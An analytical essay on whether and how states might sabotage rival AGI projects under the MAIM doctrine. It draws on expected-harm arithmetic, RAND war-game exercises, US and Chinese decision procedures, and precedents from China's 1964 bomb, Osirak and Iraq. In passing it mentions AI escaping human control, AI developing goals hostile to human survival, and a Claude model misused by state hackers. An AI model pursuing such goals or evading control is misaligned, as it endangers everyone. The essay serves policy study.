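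The expected harm from sabotage should also include the risk of war. Suppose that sabotage itself does 1 unit of harm, and that a war and a dangerous project left alone would each do 1,000. If sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war, its expected harm rises from 1 unit to 51, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. The government would still sabotage flagged projects but would now leave the others alone. If the chance of war is 20%, the threshold is 20.1%, and the government would leave even flagged projects alone.

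When war would be about as bad as the loss, the rough rule is that a government should act only if the project is more likely to be dangerous than the sabotage is to start a war. If war would be twice as bad, as a nuclear war might well be, the project has to be twice as likely to be dangerous as the sabotage is to start a war.

Officials would also have to guess the chance of war, which may not be small. Delaney's forecast implies a 40% chance that the United States would not back down after serious Chinese sabotage, though not every such case would end in war. The calculation also optimistically assumes that sabotage works. If it succeeds only half the time, the threshold doubles. But leaving a dangerous project alone could also lead to war, and a careful government would include that in *L*.

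The same arithmetic partly explains the appeal of MAIM's escalation ladder. Mild, covert sabotage does little harm, so a government can justify it on weaker evidence than a missile strike would need. But weaker evidence means more false alarms, so mild sabotage would often hit harmless projects. And the harm stays small only if the target can tell that the sabotage was meant to be mild.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI at all

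The example's assumption that 2% of suspect projects are dangerous is also a guess. Intelligence agencies often have past cases to learn from, but nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no record to base the figure on. If it were one in 500, a project flagged by the same agency would have about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. If it were one in five, the chance would be 69%.

An American analyst's starting figure for a Chinese project depends partly on what China is trying to do. Specialists disagree about China's aims even though they read many of the same public documents.

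Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told an April congressional hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and were not aiming for AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes officials who care most about state control and about spreading AI through every level of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it.

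The Wire China reports no signs of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. This is decent evidence against a crash programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which would need so many chips and buildings that they should show up in customs records and satellite images. It is much weaker evidence that no small team with a good idea is working on AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, interprets the record the opposite way. Its *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the goal of AGI from a Politburo session that Xi Jinping held in 2018, through local AGI initiatives that began in 2020, to AGI-linked targets in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025. A companion analysis (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) adds that Xi urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in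 AI. It argues that China is pursuing adoption and frontier research together, that each supports the other, and that the label "application-first" describes only half of Chinese policy.

If so, evidence of adoption does not count against an interest in AGI. But Xi's remark is only weak evidence of that interest, since a leader who just wanted useful AI in factories could have said the same thing.

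The CNAS report considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is probably best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

More recent evidence concerns companies as much as the government. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones on self-improving AI. By November, some were saying so openly. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but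 not yet superintelligence.

Also in November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase as the looser "intelligence burst".

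An American official could plausibly cite the *Qiushi* article as evidence that China understands the danger and might cooperate, or as evidence that China thinks an intelligence explosion is possible and will want to achieve one first.

The evidence suggests that China is not running a national crash programme for AGI, but that its leaders are increasingly interested in AGI and several of its companies want AI to improve itself. "Is China pursuing AGI?" is therefore a poor question for an official deciding on sabotage. A company could begin recursive self-improvement while its government was mainly interested in using AI in factories, and a government could change its mind within a few months. The official would need to know about a particular project, and the public debate about national strategy offers little help with that.

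CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It also warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so even tracking that works well could leave officials unsure whether AGI had already emerged.

### How people decided in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might handle this kind of decision, although it gave them better evidence about China's aims than real officials have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior American national security officials in a meeting chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor. They discussed options their staffs had prepared and recommended a course of action to the president.

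In the first turn, they received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed amounted to AGI and wanted direct government support.

The scenario specified China's intention, budget and deadline, but participants still had to judge whether anyone could achieve AGI in 12 months and whether the American company had really done it. The second claim should have been easier to check, because the company was at home and asking for help, so officials could presumably have visited it and looked at its models. They would have no such access to the Chinese programme.

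Participants wanted the government to understand frontier AI in the United States and abroad much better. In particular, they wanted it to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. That assessment would help estimate *L* in the worked example.

Everyone had the same intelligence reports, but their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about that advantage. Those beliefs affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to favour countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who put safety first were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

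Participants often proposed measures unrelated to stopping China, such as capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some looked for ways to give American companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A government that fears a rival's project can also respond by speeding up its own, which may then look destabilizing to the rival.

Predd and colleagues also report that participants who expected a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's traditional processes. This is worrying because someone might catch a false alarm during those processes. People who set *L* high need less evidence before they act, and in these exercises they also favoured responses that would leave less time to check that evidence.

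RAND used the same format for another exercise, Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times. In that exercise, participants had to consider a response before anyone knew for certain who or what was behind an attack.

These exercises are weak evidence about what a real government would do. Girven, in an account of the series, says that each lasts two hours and that the goal is preparedness, not prediction. Participants who recommend a risky policy do not have to live through the war that might follow. They also play only the American side, so no Chinese team can misread their decision or react to it.

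All six runs also used the same scenario, including the reports about the Chinese programme. Two Moonshots can therefore show that people disagree when they have the same evidence, but not how much their views would change with better evidence. RAND could test this by giving some groups a well-sourced report and others a single doubtful one, and seeing whether the groups with the doubtful report recommended more caution.

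## Which states, and which officials, would make the decision

Under MAIM, any state may judge any rival's project. But to act on its judgment, a government has to see the project, disable it and withstand any retaliation, and few governments can do all three. The United States, as the strongest state, can do more about its suspicions than any other. In RAND's exercises, American officials judged a Chinese programme.

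### Who could act on a judgment

The United States is probably weakest at finding out what rival AI projects are doing. According to 观察者网, Stokes acknowledged that for decades the American government and its intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets by spying.

China probably knows more about American AI projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones. Delaney, like Arnold, doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out. He adds that following a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. China could therefore understand an American project accurately and still misjudge what it would lead to.

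The United States leads in AI by a matter of months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 观察者网 also cites. A state that is ahead gains little from sabotaging a rival's project unless it fears that the rival will lose control of its AI. A state that is behind has much more to fear, so the leading state is the most likely target. In Stokes's scenario, the United States would want to intervene only after a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through robotics. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him on how a "laggard state" might then sabotage the leader.

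Such a surprise is plausible. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek had developed a way to cut the computing power and memory its models need, and that other Chinese developers, such as Z.ai, had adopted it. Moonshot AI found a different method that also handles texts of up to a million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). These savings also weaken export controls on chips, the mildest way the United States has of slowing China down.

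The comparison is less clear for cyberattacks. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes China as the world's most prolific state hacker. But most hacking is spying, and a state that can copy a company's files may not be able to stop the company's work for long. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts.

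JPMorganChase analysts write that Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and that such models could widen the gap between states' cyber capabilities overnight. They also expect China to develop comparable technology, so any American advantage may be short-lived. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, however, argues that automation helps least in the most sophisticated state operations, because an attacker with a specific target and goal needs creativity and deception, and an AI agent adds uncertainty. Sabotaging a particular AI project is that kind of operation. Neither the US nor China can be confident that a cyberattack alone would delay the other for long.

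If cyberattacks failed, the United States would have more options than China, because it has bases and allies close to China and China has nothing comparable near the American mainland. The Chinese government might therefore have to choose between sabotage too mild to work and an attack that could start a nuclear war.

Russia has capable hackers, a large nuclear arsenal, and few frontier data centres that a rival could hit in return. As Delaney noted, it may also have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. But if Russia held back only the United States, China would take the lead and Russia would have to worry about a neighbour with superintelligence, so it would probably have to hold back both countries.

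Middle powers can do little against data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, but some data centres are closer to them. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The drones caused structural damage and disrupted the centres' power. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Guards also threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

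Iran attacked ordinary cloud services in retaliation, during a war that had already started. It had not judged any AI project to be destabilizing. It also had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace, because it was already being bombed. Still, the attack showed that a state with no frontier AI of its own can damage a rival's data centres if they are within reach. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly want to target such sites. By building in the Gulf, American companies are increasing the number of states that could act against them.

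The following comparison is rough, and the entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| | Seeing the project | Disabling it | Absorbing retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Good on chips and buildings, weaker inside Chinese companies | Strongest overall | Strong, but has the most AI to lose |
| China | Good, especially inside American companies | Strong at hacking, with few options between hacking and war | Strong, but also has much to lose |
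| Russia | Capable spies, fewer AI specialists to advise them | Capable of cyberattack and covert sabotage | Large nuclear arsenal and little frontier AI to lose |
| Middle powers | Mostly dependent on allies and public information | Mostly limited to nearby sites | Weak, unless they have nuclear weapons or are already at war |

Other states would also judge which AI projects were dangerous enough to sabotage, but the strongest state could act on more of its judgments than any of them. This inequality is hardest to defend when the danger is loss of control, which would threaten every country. A government in Brazil or Indonesia might conclude, on good evidence, that an American project was about to lose control of its AI, and it could protest but not stop the project.

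### China as the saboteur

In Delaney's forecast, China makes the decision. He gets his figure of roughly 25% by multiplying three probabilities: 70% that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it then sets American AI back by at least six months, and 60% that the United States then backs down. By "nearly powerless" he means that the Communist Party would be ousted or China would stop being a great power.

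The 70% is about what Chinese leaders will believe, and they could be wrong. His estimates imply at least a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China attacks, since they count only attacks that cause a delay of six months. The headline 25% leaves out the roughly 17% of cases (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) in which China sets back American AI and the United States refuses to give in. These are probably the most dangerous cases in his forecast.

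Delaney's multiplication also leaves out a better outcome, in which the United States slows down because it fears sabotage and China never has to attack. MAIM would work perfectly in that case, but his second step requires actual attacks. He recognizes this possibility elsewhere, writing that if Washington expected to be sabotaged and then back down, its best strategy might be not to race visibly.

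Delaney gives reasons for doubt at each step. Chinese officials may find it hard to take talk of decisive advantages seriously. They may fear escalation, or think they can copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. Even if they were convinced that sabotage made sense, they would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start, though less so if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. The United States might also think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

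He multiplies the credences as if they were largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. A firm American threat to retaliate would therefore lower the second credence as well as the third. No comparable estimate exists for Russia. A forecast with several possible saboteurs would have to add their chances of acting together.

### Who could authorize an attack in Washington

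RAND's exercises modelled the meeting on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. The real discussion could plausibly take place there, but the committee can only advise the president. The kind of attack determines who has to approve it and who outside the executive branch hears about it.

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. By law, the president must sign a "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also notify the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. A president who gives no advance notice must inform Congress later and explain the delay.

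These members of Congress can't veto an operation, but they can object in private, and Congress can later refuse to fund it. They also can't easily ask outside experts whether the intelligence is any good, because it is secret. In a finding on a Chinese AI project, the president would have to explain why sabotage served American interests, but the law doesn't require the president to show an independent body that the project was dangerous.

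Military cyber operations face even less review beforehand. In 2018 Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", which is exempt from the rules for covert action, so the Pentagon can carry them out without a presidential finding. It must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation. Also in 2018, President Trump signed a classified memorandum that let the defence secretary approve some operations that had previously needed wider agreement across the government. The current rules are also classified, so outsiders cannot tell how junior an official could authorise the sabotage of an AI project.

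In 2018, Congress also authorized the military in advance to disrupt active cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Training a powerful AI model is not a cyberattack, so this authorization would not obviously cover sabotage under MAIM. But if the project had also supplied hackers with tools, government lawyers might be able to argue that the authorization applied.

Officials could also delegate some decisions to software. According to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, Trump promised in his March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents to increase the scale of both defence and disruption. An official might then approve a broad campaign and leave an AI agent to choose the individual steps, although a careful government would want a person to make any choice that could start a war.

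An air strike would be much more public. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes without a vote. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report to Congress within 48 hours and generally limits unauthorized hostilities to 60 days, but an attack on a few data centres could be over in one night, before the report was due.

The courts would probably not review the decision either. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the attack had been justified, because it considered that a political question for the other branches of government.

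A government can justify the milder forms of sabotage on the escalation ladder with weaker evidence. These are also the easiest to keep secret, so the fewest people would check the government's doubtful judgments. Secrecy does make it easier for a rival to back down, because the rival has not been publicly humiliated. But if the United States secretly sabotaged a harmless project, the public might never learn of the mistake.

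### What is known about Beijing

Much less is public about who would decide in China. Xi Jinping chairs both the Communist Party's National Security Commission and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In 2024 China set up a Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, runs its own hacking operations and sometimes hires private contractors for them.

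A physical attack on American soil would almost certainly need Xi's approval, but a cyberattack on an American AI company might not, especially if it began as spying. A contractor who damaged a training run while stealing a model might cause a crisis that nobody in Beijing intended.

Delaney treats both countries as unified actors, which he thinks is somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many important decisions about AI. He expects the US government to take more control if China starts sabotaging American projects. A unified government can decide faster, but it may be worse at catching its own mistakes. China has no independent legislature that can question its intelligence agencies, and Xi has removed several senior members of the Central Military Commission in recent years. Chinese officials who doubted that an American project was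 dangerous might hesitate to say so.

In July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which a bipartisan group of House members played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That is a sensible way to imitate how Chinese hackers usually behave, but it is little help in predicting how Xi would decide whether to attack a project that might produce superintelligence, because no leader has faced that decision.

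### Advice from competitors

Officials in Washington or Beijing would need experts to tell them what a rival's project could do, and many of the best experts work for AI companies. Experts at American companies would be assessing Chinese developers that compete with their employers.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's because AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power. It also argues that only a limited time remains to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic may be right, and its staff may sincerely believe this. But the company also benefits if Washington takes the Chinese threat seriously and makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete.

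Sometimes a company has evidence that nobody else has. In November 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign. Kraprayoon and Ee cite this as a sign that China also sees the potential of AI agents for hacking. Anthropic was well placed to notice the campaign because it could see how the hackers used its model. A government shouldn't ignore such a warning because of the company's commercial interests, but it should look for independent evidence before acting.

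Companies can also influence what officials fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how members of the Biden administration became concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in policy circles at the time: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage. An official who believes all three will expect a very large loss if a rival succeeds, and in the earlier worked example, a large enough loss made the intelligence irrelevant. The title suggests that Silicon Valley was largely responsible for spreading this view, though officials may also have found the arguments convincing on their merits.

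Government laboratories and outside evaluators could give a second opinion. They would usually need the companies' cooperation to assess American models, and would have to rely on whatever spies could find to assess unreleased Chinese ones.

### The proposal to rehearse an intervention

CNAS published Stokes's report on 27 August 2026. Its nine main recommendations include the exercise on intervening against China and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. But Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and he noted that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved since Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May.

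The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he asked the government to consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system. He thought stealing the technology would be justified "legally and normatively" because of China's alleged theft of American intellectual property. China could use a similar argument about American spying.

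At an online event on 3 September, Stokes called on defence and intelligence agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy.

Deciding in advance what evidence is needed is a better idea than the headlines suggested, because officials will then find it harder to lower the standard in a crisis. But the agencies that set the standard would also collect the evidence and judge whether it was good enough, and they would probably keep all of this secret.

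In 看看新闻全球眼's version of this remark, the agencies would need the intelligence to carry out a strike. That would include intelligence for choosing targets, which is useful even to a government that has already decided to strike. Stokes also said that agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack, so a Chinese reader could reasonably worry about both meanings.

Stokes called force the option most likely to lead to war. He also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, and he wanted planners to consider the risk of a general war. He was less worried about cyberattacks. Wilkins quotes him as saying they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that attacking data centres over how China "might or might not" use them in future would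 be "the height of recklessness".

Stokes asked the government to study and rehearse the decision, and did not recommend bombing anything at present, but news coverage came to overstate the proposal. The South China Morning Post story, which also appeared as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), kept the word "consider". A week later, the headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described an insane proposal that the United States should bomb Chinese data centres. A foreign government judging American intentions from news coverage could easily mistake Stokes's request for a recommendation to bomb.

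The reaction in Chinese media was hostile. 看看新闻全球眼 called the report inflammatory and interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, under a headline that attributed such talk to American anxiety. WinFuture reports, without naming the outlets, that Chinese state media likened the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. 观察者网 noted that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but wrote that discussing strikes so openly would poison the atmosphere and that competition in technology was no reason to go to war.

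Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance in Washington later that month. Stokes did not expect a breakthrough on the main issues, and said the best case was that both sides would find the talks "constructive".

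## Earlier decisions to attack a rival's weapons programme

Stokes wanted officials to prepare for AGI as an earlier generation had prepared for nuclear weapons. That generation and later ones also had to decide whether a rival's weapons programme was dangerous enough to attack. The United States considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026. For the older cases, archives and later inspections show how good the officials' judgment was.

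### China, 1963–64

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in 1955, and by the early 1960s American officials expected a Chinese test within a few years. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to reconstruct how two presidents and their advisers considered stopping the programme by force.

President Kennedy never set a precise test for when to act against China's nuclear programme. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly as to be "intolerable", and that the United States should therefore be ready to act unless China gave up the effort. MAIM's "unacceptable risk" is much the same test, and neither includes a way to measure the danger. Kennedy had no thorough analysis of what China would do with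 a bomb, because nobody in the government had written one.

The evidence about the programme was also poor. In July 1963, after many more satellite and spy-plane flights, analysts still warned that they could not judge it with much confidence. They assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' had. They mistook a uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French one. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was less than half the size needed, when it was only months away from producing enough material for a bomb. Taiwan's intelligence service believed Lanzhou was already active, but apparently nobody in Washington took this seriously.

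Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised in April 1963 that it was unrealistic to use open force alone, because China might retaliate and other countries would find the attack hard to accept. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He played down the danger and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained". Politically, he could hardly join the United States against another communist state, so his answer was not an independent assessment of the threat.

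The main challenge to Kennedy's view came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council. In 1963 he finished a long study of what a Chinese bomb would change, and concluded that the bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, and that China would probably use a small arsenal to deter attacks on itself. He expected political trouble, as China's neighbours might lean towards Beijing, but thought the United States could deal with that by reassuring its allies.

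In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on attacking China's nuclear sites. He saw some advantages, such as giving India less reason to build its own bomb. But American intelligence might have missed some sites, an attack would delay the programme by perhaps only four or five years, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Rostow (1964), who headed the planning council, sent the study to Bundy with a covering memo, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. The memo described the study as the broad consensus of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA.

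Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack as legitimate if China was openly flouting worldwide arms control agreements. But no such agreements existed yet, and by the time governments had negotiated them, China would probably have tested a bomb and become an established nuclear power.

Bundy was not convinced. He and a colleague complained that a paper summarizing Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, then sent a short version to President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy. On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary and the CIA director met and decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider striking the nuclear sites only if war broke out for some other reason. The president agreed the same day. Bundy raised the issue with the Soviet ambassador again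 later that month, and found that he already took a nuclear China for granted.

Burr and Richelson give several reasons for President Lyndon Johnson's decision not to attack China's nuclear programme, but cannot say how much each one mattered. The president did not want a war with China while he was trying to limit the one in Vietnam, he was running for election as the peace candidate, and the Soviet Union would not help. Burr and Richelson also don't know how closely he read Robert Johnson's work.

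China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, the CIA had predicted that China would not test one until after the end of the year because it would not have enough plutonium. The day before the test, the agency's scientists expected one within six to eight months. But the bomb used uranium. If the United States had sent saboteurs only to Baotou, which Johnson's study treated as the most manageable target, it would have risked a war and left the uranium plant at Lanzhou running.

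Officials therefore misjudged the programme's fuel, sites and timing, but the decision not to attack still looks sound. Johnson's forecast that a nuclear China would be cautious proved far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy. In the earlier worked example's terms, he had argued that *L*, the loss from leaving the programme alone, was smaller than they thought and that *C*, the harm from an attack, was larger. By September 1964 US officials were more certain than ever that China was close to a bomb, but they were less willing to attack.

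Another government official, George Rathjens, objected that Johnson had underrated the chance to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It was also reasonable to worry about Mao, who spoke casually about nuclear war. If China had been more reckless, Kennedy might have looked wise. Still, the episode shows that officials can correctly predict a rival's breakthrough and be badly wrong about how much it will change.

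### Osirak, 1981

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor from France, usually called Osirak, and built it near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started running. Israel announced the attack the next day, in a statement that the UN Security Council circulated as *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government had made the decision. Its stated test was that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. It said that sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" had shown that the reactor's purpose was to make atomic bombs. It said it acted when it did because the reactor would start running in July or September, and bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

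Israel attacked in June because its opportunity was about to disappear. That did not mean Iraq was about to have a bomb, let alone use one. MAIM's argument for early sabotage is similar, and both require a government to decide when it knows least about what the project will become.

When Israel announced its attack on the Osiraq reactor, it said that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had stressed that the reactor was for use against Israel alone. But according to a document in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the Iraqi text behind this claim attributed that view to Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, and "Zionist circles". Saddam does not appear to have made the statement himself. Israel had better evidence of his intentions, though. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that in 1975 Saddam publicly called the purchase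 of the French reactors the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and that in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, had visited the reactor. Its head, Sigvard Eklund, told the Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that inspectors had last checked the fuel in January and found none missing. He said Iraq might have been able to produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, but only by surrounding the reactor core with extra uranium, which an inspector would see. Israel claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor, a figure it later corrected to four metres. Eklund said inspectors knew the room well. It held machinery for the control rods, and its shielding made it useless for producing plutonium.

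Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, answered that the inspections proved little. According to the record of the meeting, he said a country could reject inspectors it disliked, had advance notice of visits, and only had to show what it had declared. Since 1976 all the inspectors had been Soviet or Hungarian, and Iraq had kept the agency out for a time during its war with Iran. Blum also asked why a country with so much oil needed nuclear energy, why it wanted such a large research reactor, and why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when France had offered a safer kind.

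Some people at the IAEA had asked these questions too. Blum quoted an unnamed person there who said that many colleagues thought Iraq probably wanted to make nuclear weapons one day. The agency's accounts could show that Iraq had not diverted any material so far, but not what it planned to do later.

Experts also disagreed about how dangerous the reactor was. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced each year: about 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, so producing enough for one would have taken less than eight months on the Israeli estimate and five years on the CIA's. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was most likely. All these estimates assume that Iraq could have hidden the work, which Reiter doubts. Making enough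 plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, with French technicians on site every day, and France would have stopped supplying fuel once it found out.

The legal argument was about imminence. Lawyers often use a test from the 1837 *Caroline* affair, when British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. It allows a state to strike first only if the need to defend itself is immediate and leaves no time to deliberate. Blum called it absurd to apply such an old rule to nuclear weapons, and quoted the jurist Humphrey Waldock as saying that a state need not wait for a first and "perhaps fatal blow". Iraq's delegate then read out the whole passage, which says that a threatened state must first go to the United Nations, and may act alone only if the UN fails and an attack is "manifestly imminent".

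On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, noted that the IAEA had applied its safeguards in Iraq satisfactorily, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It also said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". Ireland had told the Council that Israel's claim to a right to repeat such an attack was "deeply worrying".

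The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador said Israel had violated the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether an attack might have been acceptable later. Iraq's foreign minister complained that the prospect of an American veto had kept the Council from imposing sanctions. Blum said that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

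Historians still disagree about whether Israel was right about the reactor. Using Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the attack. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her view that the existing nuclear programme lacked direction and that political support for a weapons option was inconsistent. This is hard to reconcile with Reiter's account of Saddam's 1979 order, unless Saddam's scientists had done little to carry it out. Saddam probably wanted a bomb, but the reactor was a poor way to get one and was not the near-certain bomb factory that Israel described.

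Blum was right about one weakness of inspections, that they can miss secret work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent much of the 1980s on a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Governments remembered this in 2003, when they were deciding whether to invade Iraq.

### Iraq, 2003

In September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy that changed the test for striking first. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could attack without the visible preparations that lawyers had looked for, so the United States had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to its enemies' aims and capabilities. It also argued that the risk of inaction grew with the threat, and that the United States might have to act even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain.

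This is close to the reasoning in the earlier worked example when *L* is very large. The administration called such action preemptive, although much of what it described was preventive. Reiter notes that several of its senior members, including Vice President Dick Cheney, publicly credited Israel's attack on Osirak with keeping Iraq from getting the bomb. The United States had joined in condemning that attack.

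President George W. Bush decided to invade Iraq after Congress authorized him to use force in October 2002. That month, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it did not think the evidence showed a serious effort to build a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's experts on enrichment, thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. German intelligence was handling a key source on biological weapons, a defector code-named Curveball, and the CIA had not been able to question him.

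UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after three months his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was more cautious because Iraq had still not accounted for some of its old weapons. He wanted months to finish the work.

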